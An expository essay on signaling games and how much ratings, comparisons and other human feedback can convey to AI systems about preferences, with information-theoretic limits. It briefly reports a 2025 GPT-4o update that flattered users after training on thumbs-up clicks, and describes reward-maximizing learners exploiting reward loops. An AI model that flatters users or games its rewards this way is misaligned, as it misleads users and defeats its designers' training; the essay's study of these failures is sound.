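# How much a learned signaling convention can convey about human preferences

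## Signaling games and the feedback people give to learning systems

A signaling game is a model of communication between a sender, who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver, who sees only the sender's signal and acts on it. Philosophers have used such games since the late 1960s to explain how words and gestures come to have meanings, and there are closely related games in economics, biology and linguistics. Signaling games also describe a problem in machine learning. People tell learning systems what they want through rewards, star ratings, comparisons and written comments. If nobody has fixed the meaning of these signals beforehand, the person and the system have to arrive at one by adjusting to each other. How much the resulting convention conveys about the person's preferences is an open question.

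### Lewis's game

The model goes back to *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis set out to defend the platitude that language rests on convention. W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, and that people could not have agreed on their first language without already having a language to negotiate in. Lewis replied that a convention needs a coordination problem rather than an agreement. In a coordination problem, people do well by fitting their actions together, and more than one way of doing so would work.

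Lewis gave an example from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where for some years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. It became customary for the original caller to ring back while the other person waited. The opposite custom would have worked almost as well, but once this one existed, anyone who expected the others to follow it did best by following it too. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, Lewis's definition adds further conditions, among them that people could have followed some other regularity instead, which makes a convention arbitrary.

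Paul Revere's lanterns are a simple example of a signaling convention. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Revere has to prepare the defense but can see only the lanterns in the belfry. One lantern for land and two for sea works, and so does the reverse. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* presents the case as a payoff table in which both men earn 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they use different ones. The lanterns are what economists call cheap talk, signals that cost nothing to send and do not themselves affect anyone's payoff.

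In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) describes the general version of the game. Nature picks a state at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and if the receiver picks it, both players get the same positive payoff; otherwise both get nothing. The players therefore have two rules to find, the sender's rule from states to signals and the receiver's rule from signals to acts. Whether the act fits the state depends on both rules together.

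The signals have no meaning at the start. Skyrms makes this precise by showing that, for any pair of rules, swapping the signals in the same way for the sender and the receiver leaves the payoffs unchanged. Nothing in the game favors one code over its rearrangements, so whichever code the players end up with is conventional in Lewis's sense.

Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other. Skyrms dropped this assumption, which made the model relevant to machines. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, list four processes that can each sustain a signaling convention: natural selection, reinforcement learning (trial and error by an individual), imitation of whoever succeeds, and rational choice. Sender and receiver are roles, and one person can fill both. *Convention for One* (2026), which calls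 Lewis's account arguably still the received view, gives the example of a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night so that in the morning she will know she has taken her pill. She could as easily have chosen the upright bottle to mean the same thing.

### Three styles and three buttons

Suppose a user of an AI assistant wants each answer in one of three styles: brief, step by step, or built around a worked example. The preferred style varies from one occasion to the next, with all three equally likely, and the assistant cannot observe which one the user wants. The user presses one of three buttons, marked only with a circle, a square and a triangle. The assistant sees which button the user pressed and answers in one of the three styles. Both gain 1 if the style is the one the user wanted, and 0 otherwise.

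The state here is the user's preference, which is a fact about the sender rather than the outside world. Lewis's model allows this, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on signaling. The assistant's "gain" doesn't require feelings. It can be reinforcement, a change that makes the system more likely to repeat the choice it just made.

Here are two codes the pair might end up with.

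| The user wants | Button in code A | Button in code B |
|---|---|---|
| a brief answer | circle | square |
| step by step | square | triangle |
| a worked example | triangle | circle |

If the user and the assistant both use code A, or both use code B, every answer fits. Lewis called a convention like this, in which every state leads to the right act, a signaling system. Three buttons can be matched one-to-one with three styles in six ways, so the example has six signaling systems, all equally good. The user has 27 ways to assign a button to each style (several styles may share one), and the assistant has 27 ways to assign a style to each button. Only 6 of the resulting 729 combinations give the right answer every time.

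Now suppose instead that the user presses the circle whatever the wish, and the assistant gives a brief answer whatever the button. A third of the answers fit, by luck. Yet neither side can improve matters alone. If the user starts pressing different buttons, the assistant still answers briefly; if the assistant starts to vary its style with the button, the only button it ever sees is the circle, which is no guide to anything. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe this outcome in general terms and note that it too is a Nash equilibrium. Sending the same signal in different states is called pooling, and here the pooling is total. (It can also be partial, with two styles sharing a button and the third keeping its own.)

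A receiver's best act without information depends on the payoffs. Planer and Godfrey-Smith give a three-state table in which two of the acts earn 5 in their own state and nothing elsewhere, while a middling act earns 2 in its own state and 1 in the other two. If the three states are equally likely, the middling act averages 1.33, against 1.67 for each of the others. It becomes the best choice once the probability of its own state exceeds 3/7, with the rest split evenly between the other two. An assistant facing those payoffs and probabilities, with no information about what each user prefers, would do well to give everybody the same inoffensive answer.

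### Bits

The share of answers that fit is one measure of a code. The other comes from information theory and is independent of what the assistant does with the buttons. It starts from the uncertainty about the state, called entropy:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s)\,\log_2 P(s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$. The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any yes-or-no question with even odds. Three equally likely styles hold log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, more than one such question can settle and less than two can.

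Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the signal reduces this uncertainty, on average. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, writes it for states $S$ and messages $M$ as

$$I(S;M) = \sum_{s,m} P(s,m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)}$$

The fraction is the probability of a state after the signal divided by its probability before. Under code A, pressing the circle raises the probability of "brief" from one third to one, so the fraction is 3 and its logarithm is 1.58. The other two buttons give the same values, so the code conveys 1.58 bits, the maximum possible here. When the user always presses the circle, every probability stays at one third, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Freeborn works through the two-state version, in which each signal of a signaling system carries exactly one bit.

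An assistant can often give the right answer even when the user's signals convey few bits. If the user follows code A but hits the intended button only 80 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent, the assistant can still be right 80 percent of the time, although the mutual information drops to 0.66 bits, well under half of the maximum. Unequal preferences also reduce how much the signals can convey. If a user wants brief answers 90 percent of the time and each of the other styles 5 percent, the assistant has only 0.57 bits of uncertainty to begin with. An assistant that ignores the buttons and is always brief will satisfy this user 90 percent of the time but learn nothing about the remaining 10 percent.

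Skyrms raises the most extreme case. Suppose the user presses by code A while the assistant reads by code B. The circle, meant as "brief", brings a worked example; the square, meant as "step by step", brings a brief answer; the triangle brings steps. Every answer is wrong, yet the button pressed completely reveals the user's wish and completely predicts the assistant's act. Skyrms separates information about the state (here, the user's wish) from information about the act, and observes that both can be at their maximum while the players miscoordinate. The fault is in the decoder, the rule by which the receiver turns a signal into a belief or an act. Mutual information therefore measures what a good decoder could recover. The decoder in use may recover less, or may do worse than guessing.

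### From buttons to feedback

Feedback to AI systems has the same parts, though they take some finding.

| Feedback | State | Signal | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | how well the behavior served the person | a number | a change in how likely that behavior is |
| Star rating | how satisfied the person is with an answer | one to five stars | a change in later answers |
| Pairwise comparison | which of two answers the person prefers | a choice of one | a change in later answers |
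| Written comment | what the person liked, disliked or wanted | a sentence or more | a revised answer, or a change in later ones |

The payoff in every row is that later behavior suits the person better. Unlike in the button game, where the user presses a button and then gets an answer, a rating comes after an answer and can help only with the next one. Silence may also belong in the signal column. *Convention for One* gives the example of a shopping list, on which the absence of "cereal" is informative, and a user who never rates good answers may be sending a similar signal.

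Commercial systems use several of these channels at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals and tests new versions partly through users' side-by-side comparisons. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is a simple decoder, a rule for inferring a user's state from a click that holds most of the time. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it, thought the clicks had probably contributed, and concluded that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

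Most users already agree on what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down means, which puts these signals some way from Lewis's worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and by Cailin O'Connor, that treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree. This seems the right way to think about feedback. Using a thumbs-up for approval is hardly arbitrary any more, but whether three stars out of five is praise or a complaint is much less settled.

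Some researchers build learners for signals that have no given meaning. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, consider a smart speaker that has to learn its owner's idiosyncratic ways of showing pleasure or annoyance, and they call "agreeing on a shared code" a key issue. Their learner has to work out the code and good behavior together. It can get the code backwards, and then it serves the person worse as its own measure of success improves. To rule this out, they need to know independently that actions chosen at random mostly fail. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) poses a similar problem for a robot that, in a task such as a maze, can detect its teacher's pointing gestures but does not know which action each gesture refers to.

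A decoder has to interpret written comments, just as it does presses of an unlabelled button. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model reads a user's reply and classifies it as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers instructed the model to lean towards negative if a reply sounds neutral, so they decided for the users what a lukewarm reply means. However much the user writes, the label can convey at most 1.58 bits because it has only three possible values.

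Shared interest is the least secure assumption of Lewis's game when people give feedback to a company's model, because nobody can impose it on the person and the model. In experiments with artificial agents, the designer can impose it, as *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) does by always giving sender and receiver the same reward.

Four things can prevent feedback from conveying a preference. The channel may be too small or too noisy. The kind of signal may leave out something that matters, however often the person sends it. Learning may produce a poor convention when a better one was available. Or the person giving the feedback and the system receiving it may want different things.

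## When a reward or a rating is a learned message

How a system uses feedback partly determines which of these problems it runs into. Suppose the user in the button game can also rate each of the assistant's answers with up to five stars. Designers can build the assistant to treat a rating in three ways.

The rating can be read as reinforcement, a quantity for the assistant to collect. The stars then need no meaning, because the assistant shifts toward whatever behavior has earned the most of them. This idea comes from the psychology of animal learning. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed that people's rewards and punishments influence other people's behavior in this way.

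The rating can instead be evidence about the user's preferences, which the assistant reads with a fixed decoder. The designer writes down in advance how likely a person with given preferences is to give each possible response, and the assistant works backwards from the response to the preferences. For pairwise comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the person gets from answers A and B, then

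$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person picks A. Two equally good answers give even odds. An advantage of 1 for A raises its chances to 73 percent, and an advantage of 2 raises them to 88 percent. Training runs the formula in reverse, searching for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. The choices change the estimated rewards but never the formula.

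Finally, the rating can be a message in the sense of Lewis's game. How the user usually rates and how the assistant usually responds to ratings then jointly determine what five stars mean, and either habit can change.

The three readings lead to different behavior when a person changes how they give feedback. Suppose a user likes brief answers and gives them stars for a month, then stops because the assistant has learned the preference. An assistant that maximizes stars now gets none for brevity and will drift toward any style that still gets a few. An assistant with a fixed decoder, whose designer equated silence with indifference, infers that the user no longer cares for brief answers, and each further silence strengthens the mistake. An assistant that can learn a new meaning will also go wrong at first, but it can learn that silence means "carry on" if it has some sign, other than the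 stars, that the user is still content.

### How people reward and punish

When people teach by reward and punishment, they seem to be sending messages rather than setting incentives. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found a way to tell the two apart in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step along the garden path toward the house. If the dog takes the biscuits as signs of the right direction, it ends up in the house, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it walks back a few steps without penalty and comes forward again for more. This is called a positive reward cycle. A teacher who means rewards as incentives has to avoid these cycles, for instance by rewarding only the arrival or by punishing each step back, while one who means them as messages has no reason to.

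The experiments recreated this situation on a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right in four moves (up, up, right, right) without stepping on the four garden tiles. Online participants responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They also said which trade-offs they thought a dog would accept, such as two scoldings for three praises. Ho and colleagues used these answers to check whether a dog would gain from walking a loop, by the participant's own estimate. Feedback from 36 of the 39 participants created at least one such loop. One loop, which led up the path, into the garden and back to the start, had an average net reward of +1.20. In a follow-up,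 one group could give only physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another only verbal ones. The loops appeared about equally often, for 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

In the second set of experiments, each participant trained a single dog that the experimenters had programmed to improve. After two faultless days, participants had not removed the loop, and the same circuit still yielded +0.67. In a longer version, the circuit yielded about 0.19 after seven faultless days, too little to distinguish from zero, although participants were still rewarding the separate steps along the path.

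The third set gave the dogs real learning algorithms and ran in three versions with 180 participants each. Some participants trained a learner that maximized reward, and others trained one that treated each response as evidence of whether the move was correct. Participants taught the whole task to the learners that read their responses as evidence. They taught the reward-maximizers to stay on the path but failed to teach them to enter the house, because those learners found the loops and kept walking them. Participants did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps, and in one version they gave slightly more to the algorithms that were best at exploiting rewards. Simulated teachers that used rewards as incentives trained every kind of learner within the same time, so the task was not the obstacle. Replacing the dog with a four-year-old boy led to much the same result.

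People who are punished also seem to interpret the punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it sends a message.

This is good evidence that people do not mean their feedback as reinforcement, at least in small online tasks with imaginary pupils. It does not show whether a fixed decoder or a learned one is better. The successful learners in the third set used a fixed rule that reward probably marks a correct move and punishment an incorrect one. But the participants did not all use the same code, so a designer who fixes one decoder for everybody will misread at least some of them. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any move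 onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction.

One person's code can also shift with the learner's behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if passable and −10.8 if good. Whether people rewarded or punished the same step thus depended on whether they saw it as progress.

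MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback tracks what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action, the amount by which it beats the learner's usual behavior:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of carrying on as usual from there. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of nearly +5 while the learner nearly always takes the worst one, and nearly −5 once it nearly always takes the best. The formula also accounts for fading praise, since the advantage of the best action falls to zero as that action becomes the usual one. The researchers used COACH, an algorithm built on this idea, to teach a physical robot five behaviors. An older method, TAMER, interprets feedback without regard to the learner's current behavior, and it could unlearn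 a behavior when the praise tailed off.

COACH still has a fixed decoder, but the decoder uses more than the feedback itself. For an assistant with star ratings, the result suggests that four stars may not mean the same thing for this year's model as for last year's.

### Teaching as a cooperative game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat learning what a person wants as a game of common interest. Only the person knows the reward function, but the robot's payoff is the same as the person's reward. In the terms of Lewis's game, the state is the person's reward function, the signal is whatever the person does while the robot watches, and the act is what the robot does next. The person's actions have value apart from what they signal, so unlike Revere's lanterns, they are not cheap talk.

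In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. If $\theta = 0.49$, a person who considers only the first two items makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that the person favors staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each would have lost the person 0.02 at the start, but it could have led the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, for a net gain of about 4.

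At the best equilibrium, the person takes this into account. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The person therefore makes two staples only if $\theta$ is below 41/92, or about 0.45, and two paperclips only if $\theta$ is above 51/92, or about 0.55. Between those values, the person makes one of each, which signals little preference for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate a task in the way that teaches it fastest, rather than the way that performs it best. In their simulations, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching demonstrations led to better inferences than expert ones on every measure. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative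 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and there too the person teaches and the robot interprets the behavior as teaching.

The office-supplies game also has other equilibria. Suppose the person makes two paperclips to ask for staples, and two staples to ask for paperclips. If the robot follows the same backwards code, a person who cares only for staples ends up with 90 of them instead of 92, and neither side gains by abandoning the code on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved for the best that the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns $\theta$. They left to future research how two independent parties would reach that solution, which is the kind of question Lewis's game was designed to address.

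Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the two sides follow different conventions. A literal person does what is best for the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform an observer. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal walker uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic walker always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When a robot that starts from even odds sees the person on the pavement, it arrives at a probability of two thirds that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the walker is literal. If it assumes the walker is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unwarranted if the walker was in fact literal.

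Milli and Dragan prove that assuming teaching where there is none is never better, and can be worse, than overlooking teaching where there is some. Write $L$ for the literal person and $T$ for the one who teaches, $R_L$ and $R_T$ for the robots that respond best to each, and $U$ for the payoff that both sides share. From worst to best, the four pairings rank as follows:

$$U(L,R_T) \le U(L,R_L) \le U(T,R_L) \le U(T,R_T)$$

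The first inequality holds because $R_L$ is the best response to the literal person. The second holds because the pedagogic person acts with the literal robot in mind, and so does at least as well with that robot as the literal person does. The third holds because $R_T$ is the best response to the pedagogic person. Imagined teaching, $U(L,R_T)$, therefore ranks last, below overlooked teaching, $U(T,R_L)$.

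Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Some of these people had played only for points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that its score would add to their bonus. As the proof predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't did more damage than failing to recognize teaching. But the pedagogic robot, which assumed that people were teaching, did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people do not teach consistently. For 30 percent of the would-be teachers, the literal model described their behavior better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching explains only part of the pedagogic robot's poor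 results, and they suspect that people also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A model that predicts people's signals more accurately can still be worse at inferring their preferences, as Milli and Dragan show with a small constructed case. A designer who is unsure which code people use therefore has some reason to choose the decoder that reads less into the signal, even though it misses some of the information a good teacher puts there.

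### Whether preference training involves a convention

One could object that all this is irrelevant to today's AI assistants, which companies train largely on comparisons and ratings. The objection has four steps.

1. Two parties learn a convention only if the sender's rule and the receiver's rule adjust to each other.
2. In standard preference training, the designer fixes the receiver's rule. Bradley-Terry, or something like it, links choices to rewards before anyone has compared anything, and training estimates only the rewards.
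3. The sender's rule hardly moves either. Raters know what "better" means, and they follow written guidelines.
4. So nobody learns a convention, and results about how learning goes wrong in signaling games do not apply.

A signaling game does not require learning. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) build one in which the message is a set of a person's choices between options, and a robot interprets it with a noisy-choice formula much like Bradley-Terry. Both players know the formula and its settings from the start. Given this shared knowledge and a robot that works only for the person's benefit, the person does best by sending an honest message, at least if the choices contain no random error. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that real people and machines are unlikely to start with all of that shared knowledge.

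The third step, that raters' habits stay fixed, is the easiest to doubt. When guidelines teach raters a code, only the raters are learning. But if a company revises its guidelines after seeing how models trained on the ratings behave, the raters and the models are responding to each other through the company's staff. The decoder can change in a similar way, as when OpenAI had to rethink how it interpreted users' clicks after a 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering.

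Raters may also respond to the models themselves, as the participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study responded to the dog's earlier behavior. Comparisons offer some protection that star ratings don't. If a rater becomes harder to please in general, both rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula drop by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. But comparisons don't help if the rater's emphasis changes, for instance if accuracy starts to matter more once every answer is fluent.

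Another reply is that designers keep retraining the reward model, the component that predicts people's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, describes a procedure in which the system acts, people compare pairs of segments of its behavior, and supervised learning refits the reward function to their choices, all at the same time. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey several more recent methods that update the reward model and the language model in response to each other. One aim is to fix the mismatch that arises when the language model's answers keep changing while the preference data stay the same.

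Retraining only partly answers the objection. It changes the estimated rewards and which answers people get to compare, but not the designer's formula relating rewards to choices. Some of the methods that Cai and colleagues cover have no reward model and work directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. These methods use a different decoder, but the designer still chooses it, and people have no part in that choice.

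Users might adapt to their assistants, too, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the data that Milli and Dragan used, people who knew that a learner was watching were more likely than those who did not to visit several kinds of safe tile and to loop over them, as if to point them out. Yet participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments kept giving exploitable rewards for ten rounds to learners that were visibly exploiting them. Perhaps people adapt more readily to what they believe about a learner than to what it does. None of these participants had the months of practice with one system that a regular user of an assistant has.

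The objection therefore holds for a single training run on comparisons by paid raters. It weakens over a series of model versions, as raters, users, guidelines and reward models each have time to change in response to the others. It also applies only to the results about learning, because the number of preferences a set of signals can distinguish does not depend on whether anyone had to learn the code.

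### What supplies the payoff

Even where the two sides do learn a code, the assistant can't see for itself whether it succeeded. In the models that Skyrms and others study, learning depends on the payoff. After each round both players register whether they succeeded, and success makes the choices behind it more likely. A user who presses one of the three buttons can register success by looking at the answer. If the user then tells the assistant that the answer was right, that is another signal whose meaning the assistant has to know. If the designer uses the stars as the payoff, the assistant has nothing left from which to learn what the stars mean.

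If a reward is itself a learned message, the players need some other feedback to learn what it means. In simulations, the designer gives both players the payoff directly. Outside simulations, a second channel whose meaning is already clear, such as a purchase or a finished task, could provide that feedback. Selection from outside could also work, for example if a company replaces an assistant that loses users, although the assistant itself would receive no feedback.

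Xie and colleagues, whose smart speaker had to work out its owner's signs of pleasure, show that statistical assumptions can take the place of a payoff. In their setting each action either succeeds or fails ($r = 1$ or $r = 0$), but the learner sees only some feedback $y$, such as a gesture or a tone of voice. It searches for two things at once: a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a decoder $\psi$, which turns feedback into a number between 0 and 1. Maximizing the decoded reward alone would be useless, because a decoder that turns everything into 1 wins immediately. The learner instead maximizes the amount by which its policy's decoded reward exceeds that of acting at random. If the feedback depends on the situation and the action only through success or failure, this amount equals

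$$\bigl(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})\bigr)\,\bigl(E[\psi(y)\mid r=1]-E[\psi(y)\mid r=0]\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the true rate of success and $E$ an average. The first factor measures how far the policy beats chance, and the second how well the decoder separates success from failure. A decoder that turns everything into 1 now scores zero.

The learner can get the code backwards because two negative factors also make a positive product. Suppose there are three answer styles and the feedback is perfectly clear. An assistant that decodes the feedback correctly and always picks the right style scores $(1-\tfrac13)\times 1 = \tfrac23$. One that decodes it in reverse and always picks a wrong style scores $(0-\tfrac13)\times(-1) = \tfrac13$. The right solution scores higher because random choices fail more often than they succeed. With only two styles, both solutions would score one half, and no amount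 of data could distinguish them.

Xie and colleagues thus need three assumptions: the feedback carries information about success, it depends on nothing else, and random actions mostly fail. The designer supplies the last assumption in place of the missing payoff, and it settles only which feedback means success and which means failure. Sorting the feedback into natural groups is not enough, because there may be several ways to group it, and the feedback alone does not show which of them tracks success.

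The method also gives the user many wrong answers at first. Xie and colleagues prove their guarantee for a schedule that begins with $2K^2/\eta^2$ rounds of random actions, where $K$ is the number of actions and $\eta$ is the margin by which the right solution beats the reversed one. With three styles and perfectly clear feedback, $K$ is 3 and $\eta$ is one third, so there are 162 random rounds, and the user gets the wrong kind of answer in about 108 of them.

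The assumption that feedback depends only on success is a strong one. A user who calls one bad answer "too long" and another "too short" is describing the answers as well as expressing displeasure. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that works even if the feedback contains the action, in any encoding, and supports it with a proof and large-scale experiments. The shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues measured are a different problem, because people's response to an action also depends on what the learner did earlier. If an assistant learns a user's code while most of its answers are still wrong, the user may have switched to a stricter code by the time most of the answers are right.

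## How much a rating or comparison can say about a preference

However well a user and an assistant come to understand each other, the number of available signals limits what the user can convey. The limit follows from another way of writing mutual information:

$$I(S;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid S) \le H(M) \le \log_2 k$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about which signal the user will send, and $H(M \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the user's state is known. $H(M \mid S)$ can't be negative, so a signal conveys at most $H(M)$. With $k$ possible signals, $H(M)$ has a maximum of $\log_2 k$, reached when all of them are equally likely. So a thumbs-up or thumbs-down conveys at most 1 bit, and a rating of one to five stars at most 2.32 bits. Over $n$ uses there are $k^n$ possible sequences of signals, so the limit grows to $n \log_2 k$.

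### Ranking five answers

Suppose an assistant wants to know how a user ranks five answers. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings, and log₂ 120 is about 6.9 bits. Six comparisons can produce only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of replies, so some rankings must share a pattern, whichever pairs the assistant asks about. Seven can produce 128, which is just enough for each ranking to have its own pattern.

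Seven comparisons are also enough in practice if the user never makes a mistake and the assistant chooses its questions well. The assistant first asks the user to compare A with B and C with D, and then to compare the two winners. If A beats B, C beats D and A beats C, this gives the chain A, C, D, with B somewhere below A. The assistant then places E in the chain with two more questions, the first comparing E with C. At most three answers in the chain are now below A, so two more questions are enough to place B.

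If the assistant has to choose all its questions in advance, as in a dataset of comparisons collected once, it needs all ten pairs. The two answers in any omitted pair might be adjacent in the user's ranking, and then no other comparison would reveal which one ranks higher.

The number of bits sets only a lower limit on how many binary signals are needed, and some kinds of signal can't reach that limit. Identifying the favorite among five answers takes 2.32 bits, so the limit is three signals, but pairwise comparisons take four because each eliminates only one answer. A user who can point at the favorite conveys the same 2.32 bits with one signal.

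### Mistakes

People make mistakes, and every mistake uses up part of the channel. If a user gives the wrong reply to a comparison with probability $e$, independently each time, the capacity of the channel is

$$C = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

At $e = 0.25$, three out of four replies are right, but the capacity is only 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what perfect replies carry. Ranking five answers then takes at least 6.9/0.19, or about 37 comparisons, instead of seven.

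| Replies that are right | Agreement between two such raters | Most bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons to rank five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 7 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.71 | 10 |
| 85% | 75% | 0.39 | 18 |
| 75% | 63% | 0.19 | 37 |
| 65% | 55% | 0.07 | 105 |

When accuracy is near 50 percent, the capacity falls with the square of the margin over chance, so halving the margin means about four times as many comparisons are needed. The second column shows how often raters agree, because we usually can't observe how often they are right. Two raters who err independently with probability $e$ agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 63 percent corresponds to only 0.19 bits per comparison.

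Even 37 is optimistic, because it assumes an ideal way of spreading the information over many questions. A simple method is to repeat each of the seven questions and take the majority answer. To get the whole ranking right about 96 percent of the time this way, the assistant would have to ask each question 21 times, up to 147 questions in all. Repetition helps only if the user's mistakes are independent. A user who remembers the last reply, or has a settled but mistaken view of an answer, will repeat the same mistake.

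A fixed error rate is also a simplification. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value, so an assistant has to choose pairs carefully. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to pick either of two answers. If it knows that the user strongly prefers one but not which, and the user's replies are right 95 percent of the time, the comparison yields 0.71 bits. If it knows that the user likes both equally, the reply is a coin toss and gives no information about the user's preference, even though the assistant was just as unsure what the reply would be.

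### Stars

A star rating reaches 2.32 bits only if the user gives every number of stars equally often. Suppose a user gives five stars to 70 percent of answers, four to 15 percent, three to 5 percent, two to 3 percent and one to 7 percent. The entropy of these ratings is 1.41 bits. If the user gives five stars 90 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy drops to 0.67 bits, less than a well-chosen comparison could convey.

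Inconsistency reduces the figure further. Suppose the first user finds 30 percent of answers good but not perfect, and is equally likely to give each of them four stars or five. Knowing exactly what the user thought of one of these answers would still leave one bit of uncertainty about its rating. Averaged over all answers, $H(M \mid S)$ is 0.3 bits, so the ratings convey 1.11 bits instead of 1.41.

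Five ratings on a five-star scale can carry up to 11.6 bits, more than the 6.9 needed to rank five answers. But if the user gives all five answers five stars, the ratings don't show which ones the user prefers, while a comparison would still force a choice. Ratings can also show that all five answers were bad, which a comparison can't. Which signal is better depends on what the assistant needs to know as well as on the number of bits.

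### Bits per episode of training

A system may also use only part of the information it receives. John Schulman and colleagues estimate how much in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company. They consider policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In each episode the model writes a complete answer, often thousands of words long, and receives one reward at the end. The training algorithm then changes the model by

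$$G = S \times \text{Adv}$$

where $S$ is the direction of change that would make this answer more likely, and $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage, the amount by which the reward beat expectations. $S$ depends only on the model and the answer it happened to write. Everything that the change $G$ can reveal about the unknown reward function therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, an episode yields at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or a single bit if answers are just right or wrong. The length of the answer and the size of the model make no difference.

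In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. If training absorbs so little, a few parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The smallest version added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and it learned as well as training the whole model did. This result is consistent with the estimate but doesn't measure how much the training absorbed, because a small addition would also be enough if the model needed only a slight change for some other reason.

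One bit per episode is also a maximum. If a model solves 1 percent of the problems, its reward has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the 320,000 episodes would yield at most about 26,000 bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing. Schulman and colleagues add that the estimate may apply only to policy gradients, because other algorithms could learn from everything that happens during an episode.

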